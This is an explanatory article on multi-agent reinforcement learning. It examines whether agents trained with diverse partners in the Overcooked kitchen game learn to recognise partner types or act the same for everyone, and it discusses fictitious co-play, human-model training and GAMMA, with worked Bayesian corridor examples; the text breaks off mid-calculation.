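# Does training with diverse partners make AI agents ignore who their partner is, or learn to tell partners apart?

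## Two ways to treat many partners, and when each pays

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of computer programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error to act in a setting they share with other players. An agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to reward. The other players, or partners, may be people, other trained agents or fixed programs.

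An agent must often work with partners it has never practised with, a problem called ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it as cooperation without prior coordination, meaning no joint training, no preassigned roles and no agreed protocol. The agent cannot reprogram its teammates, although its actions may influence what they do. In drop-in soccer, one of the survey's examples, strangers form a team and have to judge from the play who would make a good striker. Similar difficulties arise in bargaining, where the players' interests only partly align.

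The common remedy is to train the agent with many different partners. The agent may learn one way of acting that works tolerably well with everyone, or it may learn to work out what kind of partner it has and treat each kind differently. Either kind of agent can get a good average score.

### Policies, types and tags

A policy gives the probability that an agent takes each available action in each situation. A history is the record of what the agent has observed and done so far. Some policies use the whole history, while a Markov policy uses only the latest observation. Which kind an agent has depends partly on how it is built. A recurrent neural network carries a memory, called its hidden state, from one step to the next, while a feed-forward network has no such memory. The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the highest expected return, or total reward, with that partner.

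A partner type is a hidden property, such as skill, habit or strategy, that can change the best response. The idea comes from the economist John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s on Bayesian games, in which each player has private information that governs its behaviour. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a black-box program that takes the interaction history and outputs probabilities for the next action. An agent that reasons about types starts with a prior probability for each type and updates it to a posterior after every action it observes. Mirsky and colleagues found that this Bayesian updating is the dominant method in ad hoc teamwork. Any policy that infers the type and responds differently to each one is a partner classifier, whether the inference happens in words, in code or in the hidden activity of a network.

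A tag is a visible marker of a partner's group or identity, such as a colour or a name, which the agent can see before the partner acts. At best, the tag correlates with the behaviour that the partner's type produces. Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision maker cannot see the features that matter and relies on group membership instead. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) applies this idea to trained agents.

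For a language model, a name in the prompt can act as a tag. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a 20-round public goods game. Each round, players chose how many of their ten points to put into a pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each model was told that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. In the first study, the opponent was actually a different model in both conditions. When both players were instructed to favour the collective good, all four models contributed less under the "itself" label, GPT-4o by about 2.3 points out of ten. With reworded prompts, most of the differences shrank to less than a point. Because both players received the label, contributions in later rounds reflect both the label and the other player's changed contributions.

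Because of that confound, the two kinds of indifference need separate definitions. A type-invariant policy acts the same in a given situation whatever the partner's earlier behaviour suggested about its type. A tag-invariant policy acts the same when the partner's tag changes but its behaviour does not. An agent can have only the first property if it responds to the tag but ignores past behaviour, or only the second if it responds to past behaviour but ignores the tag.

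Neither property means the agent ignores its partner. A cook who steps aside for a colleague carrying a hot pan is reacting to where the colleague is, and would do so for anyone. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2* that in games where every player sees everything, each agent can work out all the optimal joint plans from the current state alone, without any history. Smooth, responsive teamwork is therefore weak evidence that the agent recognizes its partner. A better test is to place the agent in the same state after two different histories and check whether its action differs.

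### Four training regimes and a kitchen

The simplest training method is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play tends to produce conventions. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both sides follow it. Researchers detect these conventions with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

Population-based training pairs the members of a group with one another. The version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) also periodically replaces the worst performers with altered copies of the best. Even a large group may not be varied, because population training encourages players to play alike when they all share one reward, according to *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021).

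Strouse and colleagues proposed fictitious co-play and found that it performed better than the methods they compared it with. They first train several agents separately in self-play, saving versions of each during training. A new agent then trains with these frozen versions, which follow different conventions because they come from separate runs and include weak players because some were saved early.

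In the fourth regime, the agent trains with a model of a human player. Behavioural cloning fits this model to recorded human play, so that it predicts the human's action from the state of the game. Carroll and colleagues treat the model's choices as part of the environment's dynamics. Like the frozen partners of fictitious co-play, the model does not learn while the agent trains, so only the agent adapts.

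Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* built by Carroll and colleagues. Two cooks move around a small kitchen grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At every timestep, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever it is facing. Carroll and colleagues scored games over 400 timesteps in five layouts. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook can do a different job faster. In Coordination Ring, both cooks travel around a central counter. Forced Coordination splits the kitchen so that neither cook can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them around it. Later researchers changed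 the ingredients, the time limit and how much the cooks can see.

### What the training objective rewards

These regimes differ in where the partners come from, but the agent's task in each has roughly the same form. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, write it for a fixed training pool. In simplified notation, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

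J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with the partner drawn at random from the pool.

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over partners and chance events in the game. The policy may depend on the agent's whole history.

The partner affects this expression only through the rewards, and the expression has no separate term for invariance or classification. Treating partners differently therefore improves the objective only if it raises the average reward.

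It is tempting to suppose that maximising an average must yield an average sort of behaviour. For a learner with memory this is wrong, and Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, show why in the simpler case of prediction. Training first draws a hidden source θ with probability P(θ), then a sequence of observations from that source, and the learner sees only the sequence. The predictor with the lowest average loss is the mixture of all the sources, each weighted by P(θ). But its prediction for the next item, given the items so far, is

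P(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past), summed over all θ.

The weights are now posterior probabilities. As evidence comes in, the sources that fit it badly lose weight, and the prediction moves towards that of the true source. If the sources are partners, the optimal learner infers each partner's type without anyone having labelled the types. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on trained networks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using prediction tasks and bandits (repeated choices among options with unknown payouts). The networks behaved like Bayes-optimal agents and had a similar computational structure.

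Training may not find this solution in a harder game. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, gave sequence models a long record of play with a fixed partner in OvercookedV2, a version of the kitchen game with restricted sight and changing recipes. The models often scored below random baselines, and their returns stayed flat as they gained experience with the partner. They had learned by imitating logged actions rather than by maximising return directly, and their test partners were hand-written programs unlike the trained agents in the logs. The failure therefore does not contradict the argument about the optimum, but it does show that agents with memory and a varied pool of training partners won't necessarily learn to recognise who they are playing with.

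### Two players in a corridor

Strouse and colleagues illustrate the problem of conventions with two agents who meet head-on and have to get past each other. Both step at the same moment, each to its own left or its own right. They pass if both step left or both step right, and otherwise they collide. The following numbers are invented to make the trade-offs exact. Half of all partners favour left and half favour right, and each steps to its favoured side 90% of the time, whatever the agent does.

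A blind policy, say "always left", matches a left-favouring partner 90% of the time and a right-favouring one 10% of the time:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

Always stepping right gives the same figure, and so does tossing a coin. Now let the agent remember one earlier passing, in which this partner stepped left. Bayes' rule divides the probability of "favours left and stepped left" by the total probability of a left step:

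P(favours left | stepped left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90.

The agent should step left next time. It matches if the partner favours left and keeps to it, or favours right and strays:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Remembering one step raises the match rate from 50% to 82%. An agent that knows its partner's type with certainty can reach at most 90%.

Next, give the partners badges. A blue badge means that the wearer favours left with probability 0.8, and a red badge means the same for right. On the very first passing, with no behaviour to go on, an agent that meets a blue badge steps left and matches with probability

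0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Suppose the partner with the blue badge then steps right. The badge supplies the prior and the step supplies the evidence:

P(favours right | blue badge, stepped right) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

A single observation has reversed the conclusion the agent drew from the badge, but the agent is less sure than it would have been without seeing the badge (90%).

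| What the agent knows before it steps | Belief in the likelier type | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Badge only | 80% | 74% |
| One earlier step, no badge | 90% | 82% |
| One earlier step that agrees with the badge | 97% | 88% |
| One earlier step that contradicts the badge | 69% | 65% |

The step agrees with the badge 74% of the time, so the last two rows give an average match rate on the second passing of 0.74 × 0.88 + 0.26 × 0.65, or 82%, the same as without a badge. The badge changes the agent's confidence but not its choice, because the agent follows the observed step in both cases. A badge would have to be more than 90% accurate to outweigh one observed step. After the first meeting, this badge affects the choice only when the partner has gone left as often as right. An experimenter who swapped badges at the first passing would therefore conclude that the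 agent tells partners apart by their badges, while one who swapped them at the second would conclude that it does not.

If the rules change so that the partner steps first and the agent can see the step, the agent no longer needs to tell partners apart. It can copy the step and pass every time. This policy is type-invariant and needs no memory, and it does better than the best classifier does in the simultaneous game.

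### Which differences between partners matter

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, turned this observation into a general rule. A driver needs to know which side of the road other people use, but not where they are going or whether their cars have manual gearboxes, because those facts wouldn't change how the driver ought to drive. They call two partner policies strategically equivalent if and only if both have exactly the same set of best responses. This relation sorts all possible partners into classes, and a partner's class is the least an agent has to know to choose its best responses.

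Their small example is a game with a shared payoff, in which the agent picks a row and the partner a column.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A is the best response to a partner that always plays C, one that always plays E and one that mixes the two, so an agent gains nothing by telling them apart. B is the best response to a partner that plays D more than half the time. If a partner plays D exactly half the time, A and B do equally well, which makes a third class. Likewise, in the corridor, "left" is the best response both to a partner that goes left 60% of the time and to one that goes left 99% of the time, so an agent would gain nothing by estimating the percentage.

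Rahman and colleagues apply the same grouping to the design of training pools. Their minimum coverage set is a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner, and would not if any member were removed. For the corridor it has two members, "keep left" and "keep right". A pool of a thousand left-favouring partners would have no diversity in this sense, because the same policy is the best response to all of them.

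Lauffer and colleagues also computed the classes for several small kitchens. Coordination Ring has a single class, although it seems to require a good deal of agreement about who fetches what and which way round to walk. Each cook can watch the other and respond, so neither needs to know anything about its partner beforehand. Another kitchen, in which the cooks must add a tomato and then an onion to one pot at precise moments, has two classes when the cooks can see each other and six when the pot blocks their view. Lauffer and colleagues explain that knowledge of the partner matters only where both players must commit at the same time to incompatible plans, which is rare in the fully visible game.

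However, the finding of a single class in Coordination Ring depends on which partners are considered. Lauffer and colleagues considered only partners that play sensibly from any state of the game, in a short version with a two-ingredient recipe. In *ReCollab*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) used extra rewards to train five types of partner with strong habits. In their Coordination Ring, an agent that knew its partner's true type and played the best response trained for it earned 188 points on average, against 44 for one default policy used with every partner. In Asymmetric Advantages, the scores were 272 and 190. The default was not necessarily the best single policy available, so these gaps may overstate the benefit of recognizing types. Even so, a pool of partners with fixed habits can contain classes that a pool of flexible partners lacks, so the layout alone does not determine whether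 types matter.

### When recognition cannot pay

If the same response is best with every partner in the pool, the agent gains nothing by telling partners apart, so training won't reward it for learning to. When the best response depends on the partner, telling them apart may help, but the agent may still be unable to learn how.

An agent without memory cannot use what a partner did earlier unless the effects are still visible in the current state. Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, proved that in some problems the best fixed Markov policy, which uses only the current state, falls arbitrarily far short of the best response to the partner's true type. Agents that have memory may not use it. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, rewarded groups of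 four agents for predicting one another's actions. Agents that trained together settled on conventions so simple that even blind agents, which received no observations, scored about 9, against 10 for recurrent agents. When the experimenters replaced two of the four with fixed programs, every kind of agent dropped below 5. They then trained new agents, with the same network designs, alongside two programs that repeated cycles of actions from a random starting point. The recurrent agents learned to identify the cycles, the memoryless ones did worse and the blind ones failed. Influence over the partner may also matter, since *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports much weaker traces of partners' abilities in agents that could not affect what their partners did.

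Time is the remaining constraint. If the players in the corridor meet only once, memory doesn't help and the agent can rely only on the badge. An agent that remembers averages 66% over two meetings and about 84% over ten. Observation also uses up playing time when the agent must act in the meantime. The system that Wallace and colleagues built observes its partner for a fixed opening period, then selects one of its stored best responses and keeps it for the rest of the game. A longer opening makes the classification more reliable but leaves fewer steps for the agent to benefit from the right response.

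## Training against a model of human players

By 2019, agents that had trained mainly against other agents were beating human experts at games such as Go and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues doubted that the same training would produce good teammates. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent can plan for a perfect opponent, and a human mistake only raises its score. When the players share one reward, a mistake lowers it for both. In one of their illustrations, the agent picks a branch that gives both players 8 if the partner then chooses well, but the partner chooses badly and both get 1, the lowest reward available.

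In the kitchen, agents and people also follow different conventions. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually allowed for only one direction of travel during any part of the job, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

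Agents from population-based training failed in similar ways, but Carroll and colleagues used a population of only three. Strouse and colleagues later suggested that such a small population may have lost its diversity. Their own population of 32 agents, trained together, did significantly better than self-play. When paired with people, it delivered about as many soups as an agent trained with a human model. Carroll and colleagues' 2019 result is therefore weak evidence against population training in general.

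### Recording people and copying them

To build a human model, Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded them playing together. They discarded games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could have managed alone. This left between 12 games (Forced Coordination) and 17 (Asymmetric Advantages) per layout, each about 1,200 timesteps long. They randomly split each layout's games into two sets and fitted a model to each using behavioural cloning. They used one model as the training partner and reserved the other, which they called the proxy human, for testing.

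Each clone was a small feed-forward network. It took in 64 hand-chosen features of the current state, such as the relative positions of the other cook and the nearest onion, and output a probability for each of the six actions. The clones sometimes got stuck, so the experimenters added a rule that made them act at random after three timesteps in one place. When paired with copies of themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in the first three layouts, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

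The agent then learned by reinforcement learning with the clone as its partner, which Strouse and colleagues named behavioural cloning play. In most layouts, an agent that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to cook, because the clone earned the reward alone. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play, in which the agent's partner is a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the clone. They skipped the self-play stage in the Forced Coordination layout, where the clone could earn nothing alone.

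### Tests with the proxy and with people

When paired with the proxy human, the self-play and population-trained agents struggled to score even as much as the clone did with the same partner. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both and came closer to what Carroll and colleagues called the gold standard, an agent trained with the proxy itself.

They ran the same comparison with planning algorithms in two layouts. One planner computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step, and replanned after seeing what its partner did. It scored higher with a copy of itself than the learned agents did with copies of themselves. With the proxy, it scored far below the gold standard, largely because it assumed efficient movement and the proxy was much slower. A planner that had the proxy's exact policy did well. A planner that had the training clone's policy often got stuck in a loop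 for the rest of the game, even though the clone was accurate enough to train with. To keep the computation manageable, the planners used human models that always took their most likely action, so nothing broke the loop once a prediction was wrong.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one of the three learned agents. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three layouts and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Overall, it did significantly better than self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01). These results exclude 41 games, including many in which participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The effect was also weaker than in simulation, which Carroll and colleagues suggest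 is because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits and the proxy could not.

### Why a score gap is not recognition

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the proxy. This gap does not show that they treated the two partners differently, because a score depends on both policies and can change when only the partner's policy does. In the corridor, for example, an agent that always steps left passes a copy of itself every time but passes a right-favouring partner only one time in ten.

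The kitchen agents, including the clone-trained one, were type-invariant by construction. Their networks took only a grid encoding of the current state as input, with no memory and nothing to identify the partner. A given state therefore produced the same action probabilities whether the other cook was a copy, a clone or a person. The partner affected only the sequence of states that the agent encountered.

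Carroll and colleagues found further signs of this mismatch when they used each policy to predict what people did in the user study. The self-play and population-trained policies predicted badly, while the clones did reasonably well. The usual gap in scores reversed from one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, where an agent and the proxy outscored two agents, apparently because the proxy's job was hard to learn by reinforcement learning.

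### What one human model can teach

Carroll and colleagues nevertheless call the clone-trained agent adaptive. They observed that it used both pots, depending on the situation. In Coordination Ring, it kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to the pot, but tended to adapt to the person's choice of route when bringing onions. They present these observations as speculative, and all of them describe responses to what the other cook is doing now, which a memoryless policy can produce. They propose that later work pursue adaptation to a particular person with recurrent networks, or with several human models from which the agent would choose the most likely one.

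Memory alone would have added little, because of what cloning does to differences between people. A memoryless clone approximates an average over everyone in the recordings:

clone(action | state) = Σ P(person | state) × P(action | person, state), summed over people.

These weights depend only on the current state, whereas the optimal predictor in the previous section weights its sources by the whole past. Suppose someone records the corridor players, half of whom favour left and half right, and fits one clone to the pooled data. The clone steps left half the time at every meeting, whatever it did before. An agent that remembers its partner's last step matches the clone 50% of the time, the same as a blind agent, but could match the real players 82% of the time. Training with this clone therefore does not reward remembering. The problem is less extreme in the kitchen, where the direction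 a cook is facing and the items on the counters give some information about earlier choices.

Strouse and colleagues' study offers a partial check because its clone-trained agent had a recurrent network. In kitchens with two pots, the agent used one far more than the other, while people used both almost equally. This fits the argument, but pot preference is an indirect measure, and the study had only five recorded games per layout, divided between the training clone and the test clone. Fictitious co-play outscored cloned-human training in this study when paired with either unfamiliar agents or people.

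Clones are also imperfect substitutes for humans when testing agents. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by cloned models and by humans in three layouts and found that the clones did not cover the full range of human play. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) instead tested agents in specific situations, much as programmers test software, and some of these tests involved memory. No agent scored above 65%. According to Strouse and colleagues, the same paper found that training with several clones instead of one made agents more robust with unfamiliar partners.

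### GAMMA and a space of partners

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, went further and replaced the single clone with a model that can produce an unlimited supply of different partners. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder reads a recorded stretch of play and summarises the player as a point z in a space with 16 dimensions, the latent space. The decoder receives z and the player's history so far, and predicts the next action. Training maximises, in simplified form,

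(log-probability of the player's actual actions, given z) − β × (distance of the encoder's output from a standard normal distribution).

The first term rewards the encoder for storing in z information that helps predict the player's behavior throughout the recording, which may include skill and style. The second term, weighted by β, keeps the points clustered around zero, so that a point drawn from the normal distribution is likely to decode into a plausible player. Points between those of two recorded players can produce intermediate styles that are absent from the recordings.

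At the start of each training game, GAMMA draws a new z and keeps it until the game ends. A GAMMA partner can therefore have habits that persist, so its early moves help predict its later ones, whereas a clone of pooled data mixes its players' habits anew at every step. The agent in training, called the Cooperator, never receives z, but its recurrent network allows it to learn from the partner's early moves.

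Liang and colleagues trained a separate generative model on games from each of three simulated populations. The first population came from fictitious co-play. The second, a maximum entropy population, came from training that rewards variety among its members. The third came from CoMeDi, which favours members that coordinate poorly with one another, so that they form different conventions. The researchers also trained a model on human games alone. For the version they call human-adaptive, they fine-tuned the maximum entropy population's model on a small set of human games and drew z from a distribution centred on the average human z instead of on zero.

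They tested the resulting agents with 80 people in one-minute games in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter. The second offers tomatoes as well as onions, and a cook who adds the wrong ingredient can ruin the soup, so it matters more which recipe the partner has in mind. The table gives average scores with people, first for agents trained directly with each source of partners and then for agents trained with a generative model of that source.

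| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generative | Multi-Strategy, direct | Multi-Strategy, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play population | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi population | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum entropy population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human games (direct = one clone) | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum entropy population plus human games | – | 91 | – | 93 |

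The generative model helped with all three simulated populations, although the gain for the maximum entropy population in Counter Circuit was not significant. It could not produce strategies that its data lacked. The CoMeDi population never learned to make tomato soup in Multi-Strategy Counter, and neither did the model trained on it. With human games alone, the generative model scored higher than the single clone in one kitchen and lower, though not significantly, in the other.

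The agent trained with a single clone did surprisingly well in Multi-Strategy Counter. It scored 85, far above any agent trained directly with a simulated population, and the human-adaptive agent's 93 was not significantly better (p = 0.43). An agent specialised for an average person can evidently beat one trained with a varied pool if the pool has the wrong kind of variety.

### Inference when partners form a continuum

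When z is continuous, the ideal learner applies the same Bayesian updating to a probability density over the whole space rather than to a short list of types. Suppose each partner in the corridor has its own fixed probability q of stepping left, with every value from 0 to 1 equally common. After k left steps in n meetings, the chance that the next step is also left is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After one observed left step, this chance is 2/3, so an agent that follows that step matches its partner 67% of the time, compared with 82% when there were two types. After ten meetings the figure is about 73%, and an agent that knew q exactly would reach 75%. That maximum is lower than with two types because many of these partners have no firm habit. The agent also learns more slowly, with the first observation providing two-thirds of the possible improvement instead of four-fifths.

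As before, the agent needs to know only whether q is above or below one half. Mistakes matter least with the partners who are hardest to classify, because their q is close to one half. If q is 0.55, stepping the wrong way lowers the match rate from 55% to 45%. With a continuum of partners, the agent therefore does not need to identify each individual, and memorising individuals is useless because the same z almost never comes up twice.

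The distribution that z is drawn from during training acts as the agent's prior. The human-adaptive version of GAMMA shifts that prior towards people. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shifts it towards partners that the agent handles badly. A second learner searches the latent space for partners that score well with copies of themselves but poorly with the agent. When it searched only for low scores, it tended to settle on useless partners, such as a cook who stands still in a corner. In a study with 40 people, the resulting agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method in Multi-Strategy Counter but did no better than GAMMA in Counter Circuit. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) generates partners from known limits on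 human perception and movement. These partners behave much like real players but vary less, and the trained agents have not yet been tested with people.

The evidence that GAMMA's Cooperator infers its partner's type is weaker than the evidence that it scores well. Participants tended to rate GAMMA agents as more adaptive than the corresponding baselines. One said of an agent that "it learned about my behavior" after it began putting onions on the counter as the participant had done. But the agent could see the onions on the counter, so a memoryless policy might have reacted in the same way. Liang and colleagues did not compare the agent's actions in the same state after different histories. In a preliminary trial, they gave the Cooperator an estimate of z. It learned faster and reached a higher score in Multi-Strategy Counter, but then got worse as it overfitted to the encoder's output.

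A related agent provides more direct evidence. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent agent with a frozen population across many generated kitchens. They also trained it to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating the partner's move. The agent scored higher with 73 human partners than the five methods they compared it with, and its hidden activity encoded how skilled its partner was. But the prediction task itself rewards encoding the partner's skill, so the result does not show that the game's reward alone would have produced that encoding.

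## Fictitious co-play: one agent trained against frozen partners and their earlier versions

Cloning and the best version of GAMMA both need recordings of people. Strouse and colleagues designed fictitious co-play to train a good partner for humans without human data.

### Building the pool

Strouse and colleagues first trained 32 agents in self-play, each for a billion timesteps. The runs differed only in the random seed that set the network's starting weights, but that can be enough to produce different conventions. The researchers saved a copy of each agent, called a checkpoint, every ten million steps. They kept three checkpoints per agent: the untrained network, the one whose reward was closest to half the final reward, and the finished agent. This gave them 96 partners, 32 at each skill level.

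They then froze the partners' weights and trained one new agent with them, drawing its partner for each game uniformly at random. The agent saw an image of the seven-by-seven cells around it, along with its own last action and reward, but none of these inputs identified the partner. Unlike the agents that Carroll and colleagues trained, this one had a recurrent network, so it could in principle work out during a game what kind of partner it had.

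### Why the partners are frozen

Suppose a population of corridor players learns together, and 60% of them happen to step left. A player who meets a random member gets past 60% of the time if it steps left and 40% of the time if it steps right. Reward therefore pushes the right-steppers to switch, and every switch makes stepping left succeed more often, until nobody steps right. This is why populations that train together on a shared reward drift towards one style.

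A frozen partner that steps right cannot learn to step left. When the new agent collides with it, only the new agent's weights change, so the new agent can improve with this partner only by learning to step right too. In self-play or population training, a collision changes both players, and the partner may be the one that adapts. Strouse and colleagues conclude that freezing partners prepares an agent to follow a person's lead.

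The argument has a gap, because a partner with frozen weights still reacts to what it observes. If a frozen partner walks around obstacles, the agent can learn to stand still and let the partner go around it.

### Tests with unfamiliar agents

Strouse and colleagues tested the agent with three groups of partners it had never met: a clone of human players, untrained networks, and 60 self-play agents that varied in seed, network design and amount of training. With all three groups, the agent delivered more soups than agents trained through self-play, in a population, or with a human clone.

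The researchers also changed the pool to see which kind of variety mattered. In one version they removed the earlier checkpoints and kept only the 32 finished agents. In others they varied the partners' networks, giving only some of them memory and making some wider than others. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in games of 540 timesteps.

| Test partner | Full pool | No earlier checkpoints | Full pool, varied networks | No earlier checkpoints, varied networks |
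|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human clone | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the checkpoints more than halved deliveries with the human clone and nearly eliminated them with untrained partners. Varying the networks made up for part of this loss but didn't help when the checkpoints were included. The number of runs mattered less. With checkpoints, a pool built from only four runs led to 8.4 deliveries with the clone, compared with 10.6 for 32 runs and 10.8 for 128. Training with 12 partners of mixed ability therefore worked far better than training with 32 experts. This fits the finding by Lauffer and colleagues that sensible partners in Coordination Ring all have the same best responses, so experts from separate runs can look different without the agent needing to treat them differently.

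It is less clear whether the agent recognises a partner's skill. An agent following the single rule "do whichever job nobody is doing" would share the work with an expert and do nearly everything beside an untrained partner. That rule is type-invariant, since it depends only on the state of the kitchen. An agent trained only with experts may rarely have seen a finished soup that nobody collects, and so may never have learned to deal with one. The checkpoint result shows that the agent needs practice in such situations, but not whether it also learns to recognise skill.

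### Tests with people

Next, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games across the five kitchens with agents from every training method, earning ten cents per dish served. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 in each comparison). After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred. They favoured the fictitious co-play agent over all the others, though only narrowly over the clone-trained one (p = 0.047). They also preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-trained one, although the two delivered similar numbers of soups, so people evidently cared about something besides the score.

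Strouse and colleagues looked for an explanation in the recorded games. The fictitious co-play agent moved in 35% of timesteps, and it moved more than any other agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. This may mean it collided with people less. In kitchens with two pots, they also measured how unevenly each player used them, on a scale from 0 (both equally) to 1 (only one). The agent scored 0.11, or a split of about 55 to 45. People scored 0.14, and all the other agents strongly preferred one pot.

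Participants' comments suggest that both the agents and the people adapted. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck. The same participant described partners that chose a role and kept to it, leaving the participant to take the other one. Here the person adapted, which would raise the score just as well. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports a kitchen study in which the human players delivered a growing share of the dishes from game to game while team scores stayed flat, so the scores did not show this change in how people worked with the agent.

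Asking people whether an agent adapted to them doesn't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues had participants rate the statement "The agent adapted to me when making decisions" after a single 200-timestep game with each agent. These ratings record impressions, and an agent that merely steps out of the way could get a high rating.

### Following the partner or mixing regardless

Strouse and colleagues call a strong preference for one pot non-adaptive and treat even use of both pots as a match with human behaviour. But an agent could use both pots evenly either by always joining its partner at the same pot or by picking a pot at random whoever its partner is. Suppose half of all people use only the left pot and half only the right. Pooled over all games, both kinds of agent would use each pot half the time and score 0 on the unevenness scale. Measured separately for each partner,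 the agent that joins its partner would score 1, while the one that picks at random would still score about 0.

The human figure of 0.14 doesn't help to choose between them. It could mean that most people had no strong preference that an agent could follow, or it could be pooled across people whose strong preferences cancel out. Either way, 0.11 and 0.14 are both averages, so their similarity doesn't show whether the agent's choices were related to those of the person it was playing with.

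An experimenter could first plot how often the agent uses the left pot with each person against how often that person uses it. The line would slope if the agent were a follower and stay flat if it were a mixer. However, a memoryless agent that walks to whichever pot its partner has just filled would also produce a slope. The experimenter could isolate recognition by having one scripted partner use only the left pot for half a game and another use only the right, then putting the kitchen into the same state and seeing where the agent goes. Erasing the agent's hidden state in the middle of a game would show whether memory matters, although in the wider kitchens the agent might also need memory to track things outside its field of view. Training a memoryless agent with the same 96 partners would provide another comparison.

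Strouse and colleagues reported none of these measurements. When they tested network design, they varied the training partners' memory but not the learner's.

In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with a maximum entropy population, the kind that GAMMA later used as a source of data. In Coordination Ring, the agent delivered soup clockwise or anticlockwise depending on where the person was standing. This may have been a response to the person's current position rather than adaptation to their preferred direction, because the code that Zhao and colleagues released reportedly used a memoryless network for this agent. That report comes from Yu, Gao and colleagues, who compared several such methods in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. They found that a recurrent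 network worked better and suggest that it infers the partner's intention from earlier moves, but they did not test that explanation separately from other uses of memory.

### The pool as a prior

For an ideal learner with memory, each partner type's share of the pool is its prior probability. Drawing uniformly from the 96 partners amounts to assuming a one-in-three chance that the next partner knows nothing about cooking. That figure results from keeping three checkpoints per run and was not estimated from human players.

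The prior determines how much evidence the learner needs before it changes course. Suppose that 49 of the 50 partners in a corridor pool favour left, and that each still steps to its favoured side 90% of the time. The learner meets a new partner, which steps right. The probability that this partner favours right is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.16,

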